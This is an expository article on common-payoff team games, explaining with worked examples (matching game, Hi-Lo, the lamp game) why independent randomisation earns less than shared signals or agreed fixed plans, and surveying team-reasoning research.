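# Why independent randomisation earns less than coordinated play in small team games with simultaneous, unseen choices

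## Team games in which nobody sees the others' choices

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on several players' choices. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for a player. In a common-payoff game, or team game, each combination of choices gives all players equal payoffs. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out in *Multiagent Systems* (2009) that nobody in such a game can gain at another's expense, so the only difficulty is coordination.

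A very small example is the matching game. Two players sit in separate rooms, each with a button A and a button B. Each presses one button without seeing what the other does. Both receive 1 if they pressed the same letter and 0 if they did not. Shoham and Leyton-Brown tell the story with two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules and do well only if both keep left or both keep right. A payoff matrix sets out the possible results, with a row for each choice of player 1 and a column for each choice of player 2:

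| | Player 2 presses A | Player 2 presses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 presses A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 1 presses B** | 0 | 1 |

In most games each cell needs a separate number for each player. Here one number serves for both.

Suppose each player tosses a private fair coin and presses A on heads and B on tails. They match half of the time and earn 1/2 on average. If both watch the same coin and follow the same rule, they always match and earn 1. They also earn 1 if both press A every time. Someone watching only one player's room could not tell private coins from a shared coin, even though the payoffs differ, because that player presses A half of the time in both cases.

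### Strategies and expected payoffs

A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as "press A". A mixed strategy is a player's own probability distribution over pure strategies. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined it as a list of non-negative numbers, one for each pure strategy, that add up to 1. "Press A" is the special case that gives A probability 1 and B probability 0.

When players use mixed strategies, each of them draws from a private random source. This is independent randomisation, and it fixes how the probabilities combine. Let player 1 press A with probability p and player 2 press A with probability q. They both press A with probability pq, and both press B with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The expected payoff is the average payoff, weighted by the probability of each combination, so in the matching game it equals

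pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If each player flips a fair coin, the formula gives an expected payoff of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If both players always press A, then p and q are both 1 and the expected payoff is 1. For any number of players and choices, the expected payoff is the sum, over every combination of choices, of that combination's payoff multiplied by each player's probability of making their part of it. The probabilities can be multiplied because the players choose independently.

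The arithmetic is the same whether or not people actually randomise before they act, and often they do not. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe several readings of a mixed strategy. In one, each member of a large population always makes the same choice, and the probabilities are the shares of the population that make each choice. If half of the population always presses A and half always presses B, two strangers who meet at random will match half of the time, although neither has randomised. In another, the probabilities describe what the other players believe about someone whose choice is definite. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses this second reading. The loss in the matching game can therefore arise between two people who each know what they are going to do, so long as nothing connects their choices.

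### Why two fair coins are an equilibrium

Although private coins do so badly, neither player has a reason to drop theirs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Nash's test for one is that every pure strategy a player uses with positive probability must be a best choice against what the others are doing.

Suppose player 2 tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B. Player 1 then earns 1/2 on average from pressing A, pressing B, or any mixture of the two, so no change of strategy helps. The same holds for player 2 when player 1 tosses a fair coin. The two coin tosses therefore form a mixed equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which at least one player randomises.

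If player 2 pressed A with probability 0.6, player 1 would earn 0.6 from A and 0.4 from B, and would do best to press A every time. Randomising is optimal for one player only if the other tosses a fair coin. The matching game therefore has exactly three equilibria, in which both players press A, both press B, or both toss fair coins, with expected payoffs of 1, 1 and 1/2 respectively.

An equilibrium can thus be a poor result even for players who want exactly the same thing, because the definition considers only changes that one player makes alone. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) applies the payoffs of the matching game to two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work, and each group is so large that it needs both taxis. Tossing fair coins is an equilibrium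 for the taxis, but it is a local minimum among the strategies in which both use the same probability, because the same small change by both raises the expected payoff. If both move from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, whereas a taxi that makes this move alone gains nothing.

### The two tables of probabilities

Replacing each payoff in the matrix with the probability of that combination of choices shows why private coins and a shared coin give different results.

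| | Private coins: player 2 presses A | Private coins: player 2 presses B | Shared coin: player 2 presses A | Shared coin: player 2 presses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 presses A** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Player 1 presses B** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

Within each half of the table, every row and every column adds up to 1/2, so each player's own choices have the same probabilities under both arrangements. The individual cells differ because private coins put half of the total probability on the two combinations that earn the team nothing, while the shared coin puts none there.

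No other pair of private coins, however biased, can reproduce the right-hand half. If player 1 presses A with probability p and player 2 independently presses A with probability q, the probability that player 1 presses A and player 2 presses B is p(1 − q). In the right-hand half this probability is 0, so either p must be 0 or q must be 1. If p is 0, player 1 never presses A, and the probability that both press A is 0 instead of 1/2. If q is 1, player 2 never presses B, and the probability that both press B is 0 instead of 1/2.

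Any probability distribution over combinations of choices is a correlated plan. Independent randomisation produces only the plans in which each combination's probability is the product of the players' separate probabilities. With two players and two buttons, a correlated plan has four probabilities that add up to 1, so three of them are free, whereas independent play leaves only p and q to choose. Aumann accordingly treated correlation as the more general form of randomisation. Players using either mixed or correlated strategies act on random events they observe, but only mixed strategies require those observations to be independent.

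If players choose using independent private signals, their choices are independent too, however complex the signals are. Brandenburger (2007) gives a short proof in *How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?* Suppose each player observes a signal and chooses on the basis of that signal alone. Given both signals, the probability of a pair of choices is a product, with one factor for each player. If the signals are independent, the probability of a pair of signals is also a product. Averaging over all pairs of signals then gives player 1's average multiplied by player 2's average, so the choices are independent. If the signals can be dependent, any joint distribution of choices is possible, because a device can draw a combination from any table of probabilities and tell each player only their own part of it.

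A correlated plan is only a table of probabilities, and players whose interests partly differ may gain by departing from it. If no player gains by departing, the plan is a correlated equilibrium.

### What makes a choice hidden

Here, a hidden action is a choice that the other players cannot see before they make their own. (Contract theory uses the same term for an employee's effort when an employer with different interests cannot observe it.) The players need not choose at the same time. If player 1 presses a button at nine and player 2 presses one at noon without learning anything in between, they are playing the same matching game as if they had moved together.

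If player 2 can see player 1's press, the pair can earn 1 every time, even when player 1 chooses by tossing a private coin. Player 2 copies the press, so the coin is in effect shared. Randomising lowers this team's earnings only when the outcome is hidden from player 2.

Nash called a game non-cooperative when each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others", and cooperative when players may communicate and form coalitions that an umpire enforces. These terms describe what the players can do, not how well their interests agree, so the matching game is non-cooperative even though its players want exactly the same thing.

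### Agreement, signal and communication

Loose talk of "coordinating" runs together three separate things that a team may or may not have.

An agreement is a set of strategies that the players settle on before play. "We both press A", for example, requires no random event and earns as much in the matching game as the shared coin.

A shared signal is a random event on which the players can base their choices. It is public if everyone sees the same thing, such as a coin on a table, and private if each player sees a different but related part. Nobody needs to have designed it. Aumann gave the example of two people who may have attended the same business school. They act independently, but a third person who does not know what the school teaches will expect them to act alike. A signal helps little unless the players interpret it the same way. If one player takes heads to mean A and the other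 takes heads to mean B, they never match and earn 0, which is less than they would earn with two private coins. The rule "A on heads, B on tails" is itself an agreement, or a convention that serves as one.

Communication during play means sending messages after the game has begun, and these messages can include facts that did not exist when the players made their agreement. In a variant of the matching game, a lamp in player 1's room shows which button pays in the current round, A or B with equal probability. Both players receive 1 only if they both press that button, but player 2 cannot see the lamp. With only a prior agreement, they earn at most 1/2 on average, because player 2 presses the right button only half the time. A coin that both players can see does not help, because its result is independent of the lamp. If player 1 truthfully tells player 2 which button the lamp shows, they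 can both press it and earn 1.

Brandenburger adapted an argument from quantum mechanics to prove a subtler result. If each player in a game privately observes some fact and acts only on what they have observed, certain patterns of joint play cannot come from signals that are independent of those facts, however rich the signals are. He suggests that an observer who expects such a pattern must be assuming that the players can talk after making their observations.

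### Where the ideas come from

Team theory began in the study of organisations. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) started a larger analysis with the team, a "particularly simple form of organization". He and Roy Radner developed the subject in their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a number of decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. Team theorists study who should decide what, who should know what, and which decision rules are efficient given those assignments. The matching game is an extreme case because its players have no information to divide.

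Signals entered game theory through Aumann (1974), *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, which set out mainly to study players who randomise with devices whose probabilities people may disagree about, such as horse races and elections. Correlated strategies were one case within that framework, but the paper became known for them, as Forges and Ray (2024) recount in a fifty-year retrospective, *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots*.

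One example uses a private signal. A device picks one of three outcomes with equal probability. It tells player 1 only whether the first outcome came up, and player 2 only whether the third did. Player 1 chooses "bottom" if the first outcome came up and "top" otherwise. Player 2 chooses "right" if the third came up and "left" otherwise. The combinations top-left, top-right and bottom-left then each have probability 1/3, and bottom-right never occurs. The players could not produce this distribution by randomising independently. Even with the signal, a player who learns that their outcome did not come up still does not know what the other will choose.

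## Why independent randomisation lowers the expected payoff

When the players of the matching game replace their two private coins with a shared one, the probability of each matching pair rises by 1/4 and the probability of each mismatch falls by 1/4. The same kind of shift occurs in any game with two players and two choices each, and it leads to a short formula for the expected payoff lost by randomising independently.

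### The loss as a covariance

Each player chooses option 1 or option 2. The common payoff is u12 when player 1 takes option 1 and player 2 takes option 2, with the same notation for the other combinations. Suppose player 1 takes option 1 with probability p and player 2 takes it with probability q. In a correlated plan with these individual probabilities, only the probability r that both take option 1 is free, and it determines the probabilities of the other three combinations.

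| Player 1, player 2 | Payoff | Correlated plan | Independent play | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1, option 1 | u11 | r | pq | r − pq |
| Option 1, option 2 | u12 | p − r | p − pq | −(r − pq) |
| Option 2, option 1 | u21 | q − r | q − pq | −(r − pq) |
| Option 2, option 2 | u22 | 1 − p − q + r | 1 − p − q + pq | r − pq |

Multiplying each difference by its payoff and adding up gives the amount by which the correlated plan beats independent play:

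(r − pq)(u11 + u22 − u12 − u21).

The factor r − pq is the covariance of the two players' choices, with option 1 scored as 1 and option 2 as 0. The covariance is the average of the product of the scores, r, minus the product of their averages, pq. It is zero when the players choose independently and positive when they tend to choose alike.

In the matching game with fair coins, p, q and the shared coin's r are all 1/2, so the covariance is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The payoff factor is 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2. The gain is their product, 1/2, which raises the expected payoff from 1/2 to 1. If the players read the shared coin in opposite ways, r is 0 and the covariance is −1/4, so the formula gives a loss of 1/2.

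The payoff factor measures how much the value of one player's choice depends on the other's. Suppose player 1 adds 3 to the team's earnings by taking option 1, player 2 adds 2 by taking it, and option 2 adds nothing. The payoffs are then u11 = 5, u12 = 3, u21 = 2 and u22 = 0. The factor is 5 + 0 − 3 − 2 = 0, so a signal that leaves each player's individual probabilities unchanged has no effect on the expected payoff. When the players should choose differently from each other, the factor is negative, so a useful signal must make the covariance negative too. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, compute the same sum for each player's payoffs in games where interests may differ. They find that almost every two-by-two game is, after rescaling, either a game of common interest or one of pure conflict.

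The covariance is also limited, because the probability that both players take option 1 cannot exceed p or q. When p and q are equal, the covariance is at most p(1 − p), which is 1/4 for fair coins, 0.09 when each player takes option 1 nine times in ten, and 0 when both always take it. A signal can therefore recover less payoff when the players randomise less.

The same reasoning applies when players have more than two options. For each combination of choices, the payoff is multiplied by the combination's probability under the plan minus the product of the individual probabilities. The gain is the sum of these results. This comparison holds the individual probabilities fixed, so it leaves out whatever the team could gain by changing them.

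### More players and more places to meet

Suppose n players each choose one of m equally good meeting points, and the team earns 1 only if everyone chooses the same one. If each player picks a point independently at random with equal probabilities, all of them pick any given point with probability 1/m^n. There are m points, so they all meet with probability m × 1/m^n = 1/m^(n−1).

| | 2 places | 3 places | 4 places | 10 places |
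|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 players** | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| **3 players** | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/16 | 1/100 |
| **4 players** | 1/8 | 1/27 | 1/64 | 1/1,000 |
| **5 players** | 1/16 | 1/81 | 1/256 | 1/10,000 |

With a public draw of the meeting point, the team would earn 1 in every cell. The payoff falls steeply down each column because everyone must meet. If the payoff were instead the share of pairs who met, its expected value would be 1/m for any number of players.

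Bardsley and Ule (2017) point out in *Focal Points Revisited* that the two-player row follows from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of equilibrium selection, if the players are perfectly rational and cannot tell the options apart. Real people do much better, because places have names and reputations. When Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if they hadn't arranged a place, the most common answer was Grand Central Station.

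Equal probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, since each player then has the same chance of meeting the rest at every place. They are also the worst strategy that all the players could share. If each of the n players goes to place k with probability p_k, the probability that they all meet is the sum of the terms p_k^n, which is smallest when all the p_k are equal. Favouring one place raises this probability, but five players who each go to the first of two places nine times in ten still all meet only 59% of the time, because 0.9^5 is about 0.59.

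Choosing without randomising does not guarantee a good result either. If four players split two and two between two places, they earn nothing, and none of them can improve the result by moving alone, so this split is also a Nash equilibrium.

### Hi-Lo, where one way of matching is better

In the matching game, the players receive the same payoff whichever letter they match on, but in the game known as Hi-Lo, one match is worth more than the other. Each player chooses High or Low, and both receive 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low and 0 otherwise.

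| | Player 2 plays High | Player 2 plays Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays High** | 2 | 0 |
| **Player 1 plays Low** | 0 | 1 |

*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) traces the game to Schelling's 1960 work and its name to the economist Michael Bacharach.

Both High and both Low are Nash equilibria. To find the mixed equilibrium, suppose player 2 plays High with probability q. Player 1 then earns 2q on average from High and 1 − q from Low, and will mix only if these are equal, so q = 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/3 for player 1. Both play High with probability 1/9, both play Low with probability 4/9, and their choices differ, earning them nothing, with probability 4/9. The expected payoff is therefore 2 × 1/9 + 1 × 4/9 = 2/3. *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games* (Karpus and Radzvilas, 2017) gives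 the same figure. The players would do better if both always played Low, which pays 1.

The mixed equilibrium earns 4/3 less than the best payoff, 2, and only half of that loss comes from mismatched choices. A shared signal that sent both players to High a third of the time and to Low otherwise would earn 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3, which is 2/3 more than the equilibrium. The covariance formula gives the same gain, since the covariance is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9 and the payoff factor is 3. The other 2/3 is lost because the players choose Low so often, and they can recover it only by playing High more often.

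For payoffs of a when both play High and b when both play Low, with both numbers positive, indifference requires aq = b(1 − q). Each player therefore plays High with probability b/(a + b), and the expected payoff is

ab/(a + b).

The mixed equilibrium's expected payoff is b multiplied by a/(a + b). Because that fraction is less than 1, the expected payoff is always lower than b, the payoff when both players choose Low. By the same argument, it is lower than a, the payoff when both choose High. When a = b = 1, the expected payoff is 1/2, as in the matching game.

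The players choose High, the better option, less often than Low, and raising its payoff makes them choose it even less. If both players choosing High paid 100 instead of 2, each would play High about 1% of the time, and the expected payoff would rise only from 0.67 to 0.99. This happens because player 2's probabilities must leave player 1 indifferent between High and Low, however much player 2 would like to reach High. With the original payoffs, matching on High pays twice as much as matching on Low, so player 2 must play High half as often as Low. If player 2 played High any more often, player 1 would always play High.

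Independent randomisation also lowers the expected payoff when there are more options. When two players mix over several options and earn something only by matching, they choose each option with a probability inversely proportional to its payoff. Bardsley and Ule discuss a case with options worth 10, 9 and 8. In the mixed equilibrium over all three, the expected payoff is about 2.98, and the players choose the option worth 8 most often.

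If both Hi-Lo players play High with the same probability p, their expected payoff is 2p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 1/3, where it equals 2/3. If both flipped fair coins, they would average 3/4. The only advantage of playing High with probability 1/3 is that it guarantees a player an average of 2/3 whatever the other player does, which is more than any other strategy guarantees. But both players want the same outcome, so neither needs protection from a partner who is trying to lower their payoff.

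### Why some definite combination is always best

If every other player's strategy is fixed, the expected payoff is an average of what player 1's pure strategies would earn, weighted by player 1's probabilities. The expected payoff is therefore linear in those probabilities. In Hi-Lo it is 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is a straight line in p when q is fixed.

For any set of independent mixed strategies, some combination of pure strategies gives the team at least as high an expected payoff. If the other players' strategies are fixed, the expected payoff from player 1's mixture is a weighted average of the expected payoffs from the pure strategies in it, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Player 1 can therefore switch to the best of those pure strategies without lowering the expected payoff, which all players share. With player 1's choice now fixed, player 2 can do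 the same, followed by each remaining player in turn, until everyone is playing a pure strategy.

The expected payoff of any plan, correlated or not, is an average over the cells of the payoff matrix, so it cannot exceed the largest cell. A pure combination that reaches the largest cell is therefore optimal among all plans. It is also a Nash equilibrium, because no player can gain by deviating from it. Emmons and colleagues credit this point to Marschak and Radner.

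Such a combination exists, but following the steps of the argument from an arbitrary start may not lead to it. At the mixed equilibrium of Hi-Lo, player 1 is indifferent between High and Low, so either can be the first replacement. If player 1 switches to High, player 2's best choice is High and the pair earns 2, whereas if player 1 switches to Low, player 2's best choice is Low and the pair earns 1. Both payoffs are higher than the 2/3 expected at the mixed equilibrium, but only 2 is the highest available.

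A team that randomises can reach the maximum expected payoff only if every combination it might produce gives the maximum payoff, since any worse combination lowers the average. Independence makes this condition hard to meet, because when two players each choose sometimes A and sometimes B, all four pairs can occur. The condition does hold when the choice between A and B doesn't affect the payoff. For example, if A and B are two doors into the same room and the players only want to meet inside, each can toss a coin to pick a door without lowering the expected payoff.

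### Would anyone play the mixed equilibrium?

These losses would matter little if nobody played the mixed equilibrium, and economists tend to assume that nobody would. The economist McLennan observes that they generally reject plainly unstable equilibria, such as the mixed equilibrium of Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game whose players prefer different meeting points.

The instability is easy to see in Hi-Lo. Its expected payoff can be rewritten as

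2/3 + 3(p − 1/3)(q − 1/3).

As with the two taxis, the expected payoff stays the same if only one player changes their probabilities. It rises if both shift towards the same option and falls if they shift towards opposite ones.

*Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements* (Echenique and Edlin, 2004) shows how a small error in beliefs grows when the same game is played repeatedly. Suppose each Hi-Lo player thinks the other will play High with probability 0.34 instead of 1/3. High then has an expected payoff of 0.68 and Low 0.66, so both play High. Each sees the other play High, becomes more confident of High, and plays it again. If each starts with a belief of 0.33 instead, both settle on Low in the same way.

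The proof needs only two assumptions about learning. Players choose what is best given their current beliefs, without trying to influence later rounds, and a player who keeps seeing choices at least as high as any they had thought possible does not come to expect lower ones. The proof covers games with strict strategic complements, in which a higher choice by one player makes a higher choice more worthwhile for the other. In two-by-two common-payoff games, this means that u11 + u22 − u12 − u21 is positive. If it is negative, swapping the names of one player's options makes it positive.

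Hofbauer and Hopkins reach the same result for two-player games with identical payoffs and any finite number of options. In their model, each player responds to how often the other has chosen each option, with small disturbances to the payoffs. Mixed equilibria are always unstable under this kind of learning, and play typically settles on a pure equilibrium.

These results give good reason to doubt that a pair who play repeatedly will stay at the mixed equilibrium. They do not rule out the pair getting stuck at Low, and they do not apply to two strangers who play only once, because the strangers have no past rounds to learn from.

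Those strangers cannot settle on a choice by best-response reasoning alone. High is the better choice only if a player expects the other to play High with probability above 1/3. This is true for both players, so each one's reason to expect High depends on the other already having one. Gold and Colman call this a "vicious circle". Best-response reasoning rules out none of the three equilibria. As Karpus and Radzvilas note, it also allows some outcomes that are not equilibria, since one player can choose High expecting High while the other chooses Low expecting Low, and both earn 0.

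Yet Karpus and Radzvilas cite experiments in which people chose High more than 90% of the time. The experiments used two versions of the game. Both paid 10 if both players chose High, but one paid 9 if both chose Low and the other paid 1. In the mixed equilibrium, players would choose High 47% of the time in the first version and only 9% of the time in the second. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a poor prediction even for a single round, and it is hard to explain what reasoning leads people to choose High.

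Several proposed answers assume what they are meant to explain. Harsanyi and Selten added a principle that rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone, but Harsanyi later abandoned it. Another suggestion is that High stands out, to which Gold and Colman reply that a combination can stand out without giving anyone a reason to play their part in it.

A third suggestion is to assume that the other player is equally likely to choose High or Low. High then earns 1 on average and Low earns 1/2. But if this reasoning were sound, the other player would also follow it and choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption of equal odds.

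### Team reasoning

Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden proposed that people in such games reason as members of a team. An individual reasoner asks "What should I do?", given what the others are likely to do. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", works out which combination of choices is best for the group, and plays their own part in it. In Hi-Lo, a team reasoner compares whole cells of the payoff matrix and finds that the best is the one where both choose High, so the circle of expectations does not arise.

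Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, apply the idea to the philosophy of joint action. Philosophers often explain cooperation by "we-intentions" that they build out of individual mental states. Gold and Sugden object that the core versions of these accounts treat all Nash equilibrium behaviour as collectively intended, even when it is not cooperative. On that view, two people who randomise independently in Hi-Lo, for an expected payoff of 2/3, would be acting together as much as two people who both choose High.

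Team reasoning differs from concern for others, which Gold and Colman show does not help in Hi-Lo. If each player values a weighted average of their own payoff and the other player's, the matrix stays the same whatever the weights, because the two payoffs are equal in every cell. The game therefore keeps the same three equilibria.

*Cooperation, Fairness and Team Reasoning* (Duijf, 2021) disputes the wider claim that no credible change of payoffs can reproduce what team reasoning recommends. It proposes a change based on people's motives for taking part in what a group does. In a simple version, if playing High gave a player private satisfaction worth more than 1, High would be best whatever the other player did. But this player would no longer be playing Hi-Lo, because only the result counts in that game.

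Bacharach and Sugden differ over when people use team reasoning. Bacharach holds that players either see the situation in terms of "we" or do not, and that games with one outcome that is best for everybody tend to prompt the "we" view. His theory includes a known probability that any given player will be a team reasoner, and team reasoners allow for the chance that their partner is not one.

Sugden requires more assurance that others will do their part. He also now accepts any convention that leaves each player better off than the most they could guarantee alone. Both players choosing Low qualifies because each receives 1, so his condition no longer selects only High. Karpus and Radzvilas consider only choices made without randomising, so they put the guaranteed amount in Hi-Lo at 0 and conclude that all three equilibria are mutually beneficial. But a player who may randomise can guarantee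 2/3, and the mixed equilibrium gives no more than that, so it does not meet the condition.

Critics ask why an individual should join the team. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a person can see that a group they belong to can achieve results they prefer to any they could achieve alone. Gold and Colman doubt that this can justify joining on purely instrumental grounds, because judging whether to act as an individual or as a group requires goals, and those goals already belong to either the individual or the group. They conclude that the case for identifying with a group has to come from morality or some other source.

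Browne (2018), in *Why Should We Team Reason?*, argues that the conditions that make team reasoning rational also make it unnecessary. In Hi-Lo, it makes sense to play one's part if the other player can be relied on to do the same. But a player who can rely on that expects the other to play High, and the ordinary best response to High is High. This objection is strong for a lone individualist among team reasoners, but weaker when everyone is an individualist, because then nobody has the reason to expect High that the argument depends on.

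Other theories explain the choice of High without teams. In level-k theory, players differ in how many steps ahead they think. Level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players respond to them, level-2 players respond to level 1, and so on. High is the best response to random play, so everyone from level 1 upwards chooses it. Assuming equal odds fails as an argument for perfectly rational players, but in level-k theory the assumption is part of a description of people whose reasoning is limited.

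Bardsley and Ule tested team reasoning against the theory that players choose the best response to a random partner, using a game in which the two predict different choices. Two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. If they pick the same number, each wins that amount, and otherwise each loses the larger of the two numbers. The team does best when both pick 10. Against a random partner, however, 10 loses 8 on average, and the best choices are 2 and 3, which each lose 5.2. Subjects played once with a partner whose number a computer drew at random and once with a partner who chose freely. The most common behaviour fitted team reasoning and not best responses to random play, although some choices fitted neither theory. In a harder version of the task, slightly more choices were of the kind that suits a random partner.

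Team reasoning predicts people's choices less well in other experiments. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, describe two earlier experiments. In one of the games, four options paid 10 for a match and a fifth paid 9. With no obvious way to tell the 10s apart, two people who both aim for a 10 match a quarter of the time and average 2.5, so the team should choose the 9. In games of this type, large majorities in Amsterdam made the team's choice, but subjects in Nottingham chose all the options about equally often. In their own experiments, Faillo and colleagues found that people were less likely to reason as a team when the team's best option looked worse than each of the other options considered individually. They doubt that any single theory explains coordination.

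Knowing one's partner well may discourage team reasoning. Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, classed 46.4% of strangers but only 20.6% of friends as playing a team-reasoning strategy. Friends' choices depended more on what they expected their partner to do than strangers' did.

High can become the only equilibrium even if only some players reason as a team. Suppose a known share of potential partners are team reasoners who always play High, and the rest choose best responses. If that share is below 1/3, a mixed equilibrium remains, because the others can play High just often enough to keep its overall frequency at 1/3. Above 1/3, High is the best response whatever the others do, so both the mixed equilibrium and the one at Low disappear. In general the threshold is b/(a + b), which is also how often players choose High in the mixed equilibrium, so it falls as the payoff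 from High rises. With payoffs of 10 and 1, one team reasoner in ten potential partners is enough.

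## When an agreed fixed plan does as well as a shared signal

In the matching game, a shared coin raises the expected payoff from 1/2 to 1, but so does agreeing in advance that both players will press A. A fixed plan can also do as well as a shared signal in far more complicated games, which is the main reason to doubt that shared randomness explains why a team coordinates well.

### The averaging argument

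Suppose the players base their choices on a shared signal that takes the value w with probability P(w). If V(w) is the expected payoff of the plan they follow when the signal is w, the team's expected payoff is the sum of P(w)V(w) over all values of w.

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the largest V(w). If the players always follow the plan for the signal value with the largest V(w), they earn at least as much as they did with the signal. For example, suppose two Hi-Lo players both play High when a die shows 1 to 4 and Low when it shows 5 or 6. They earn 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 on average. If they always play High, they earn 2.

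Sending each player a different private signal cannot earn the team more than the best pair of pure strategies, because each possible set of signals amounts to an instruction to play one such pair (Milchtaich, 2025, *Quantum Advantage in Bayesian Games*).

In Hi-Lo, this argument only repeats the point that no plan can earn more than the largest payoff in the matrix. It is more useful when the players cannot reliably get that payoff, because it compares the signal only with plans the team can already carry out.

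### What the argument assumes

The argument has four premises: the players share an objective, they can fix their roles in advance, their environment does not react to their plan, and they judge a plan by its expected payoff.

The team may be unable to keep to the plan with the highest average payoff if the players' interests partly differ, because someone may gain by departing from it. The plan may also be worth less if the team uses it every time and an opponent can learn it, because the opponent no longer has to guard against the alternatives.

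Players who are exact copies of each other may be unable to settle on different roles. In the XOR game, two players earn 1 only if they choose differently. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) found in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* that identical learning agents always succeeded if each drew a random number and showed it to the other, whereas deterministic methods succeeded about half the time.

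Players who can tell each other apart still need a prior agreement. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating a team as a single decision-maker gives the right maximum payoff but hides the question of which of several equally good combinations each player will aim for. Two strangers in the matching game face this question.

A fixed plan can do worse than a shared signal when a team cares about the probabilities of different outcomes, and not only about its expected payoff. Suppose two trucks can deliver a heavy pump only if both drive to the same village, and the team wants to maximise the smaller of two villages' chances of getting it. If the trucks always drive to the first village, the second has no chance. If the drivers randomise independently, at least one village has a chance of 1/4 or less. If they follow a shared coin flip, each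 village has a chance of 1/2.

The argument still holds if the team dislikes risk. A team that values a payoff of 2 at less than twice a payoff of 1 can put those values in the payoff matrix and average them as before. The argument fails only when the team's goal depends on the whole distribution of results. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) considers one such goal, training separate agents to reproduce a given mixture of joint choices. Agents that randomise independently cannot reproduce an even mixture of the two solutions to the XOR game, but agents that see a public random signal can.

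### Private information about the world

The averaging argument also holds when players have private information, as long as the signal reveals none of it. In the lamp game, where only player 1 sees which button pays, player 1 has four deterministic rules: press the button shown, press the other one, always press A, or always press B. Player 2 can only always press A or always press B. A shared coin can only choose among these eight pairs of rules, so it cannot earn more on average than the best pairs, which earn 1/2.

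Deshpande and Kulkarni (2022), in *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control*, prove that an agreed fixed plan does as well as a shared signal for any team with finitely many states of the world and choices. The team's expected payoff with a shared signal is an average over the signal's values, so the team does at least as well by fixing the best value in advance. The players can then replace any private randomising with deterministic rules, one player at a time, as in games without private information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that every optimal pair of randomised policies is a mixture of optimal deterministic pairs. Garrido-Merchán notes that deterministic plans are also enough for a team planning over a finite number of steps.

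Limited memory can prevent players from carrying out a long fixed plan. Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that shared randomness can make controllers with a fixed number of internal states more efficient.

The proof fails if the signal depends on the world. Suppose one value of the signal usually comes up when the lamp shows A. The plan for that value may do well only because the lamp is then likely to show A, and it would do worse if the players followed it every time.

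### Correlated noise and correlated information

*Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (Meshram, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of helper. A "coordinator" mixes the team members' actions using random numbers unrelated to the world, which does not raise the team's best expected payoff. A "counsellor" sees the players' observations and sends everyone a common message, which can raise that payoff.

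Correlation can help even if nobody receives any extra information. In a version of the lamp game, both players must again press the button shown, and each sees the lamp with probability 3/4 and otherwise sees nothing. Either a separate random draw for each player determines whether they see it, or a single draw determines this for both.

| | Players learn separately | Players learn together |
|---|---|---|
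| Both know the state | 9/16 | 3/4 |
| Exactly one knows | 3/8 | 0 |
| Neither knows | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| **Best expected payoff** | **25/32** | **7/8** |

A good rule in both cases is to press the button shown, or A if the lamp is not visible. If the players learn together, they always succeed when they see the lamp and succeed half the time when they do not, for an expected payoff of 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. If they learn separately, they always succeed when the lamp shows A. When it shows B, they succeed only if both have seen it, which happens with probability 9/16. Their expected payoff is the average of 1 and 9/16, which is 25/32.

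No rule does better when the players learn separately. Whenever at least one player has not seen the lamp, that player's choice is unrelated to it and is right half the time. The team therefore earns at most 9/16 + 1/2 × 7/16 = 25/32. Sharing a coin does not raise this bound, because the coin is also unrelated to the lamp. If each player uses the shared coin to choose a button whenever that player has not seen the lamp, the team still earns 25/32. If they toss private coins instead, they earn (7/8)² = 49/64, which is slightly less.

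More generally, if each player sees the lamp with probability r, the expected payoff is (1 + r²)/2 when they see it independently and (1 + r)/2 when either both see it or neither does. The difference, r(1 − r)/2, is half the covariance in the second case between one player's seeing the lamp and the other's, so the gain here comes from correlation in who is informed.

If the players can talk before choosing, learning separately becomes better than learning together. When they learn separately, at least one of them knows the state with probability 15/16, so by sharing what they know they earn 15/16 + 1/32 = 31/32. Players who learn together have nothing to tell each other and still earn 7/8.

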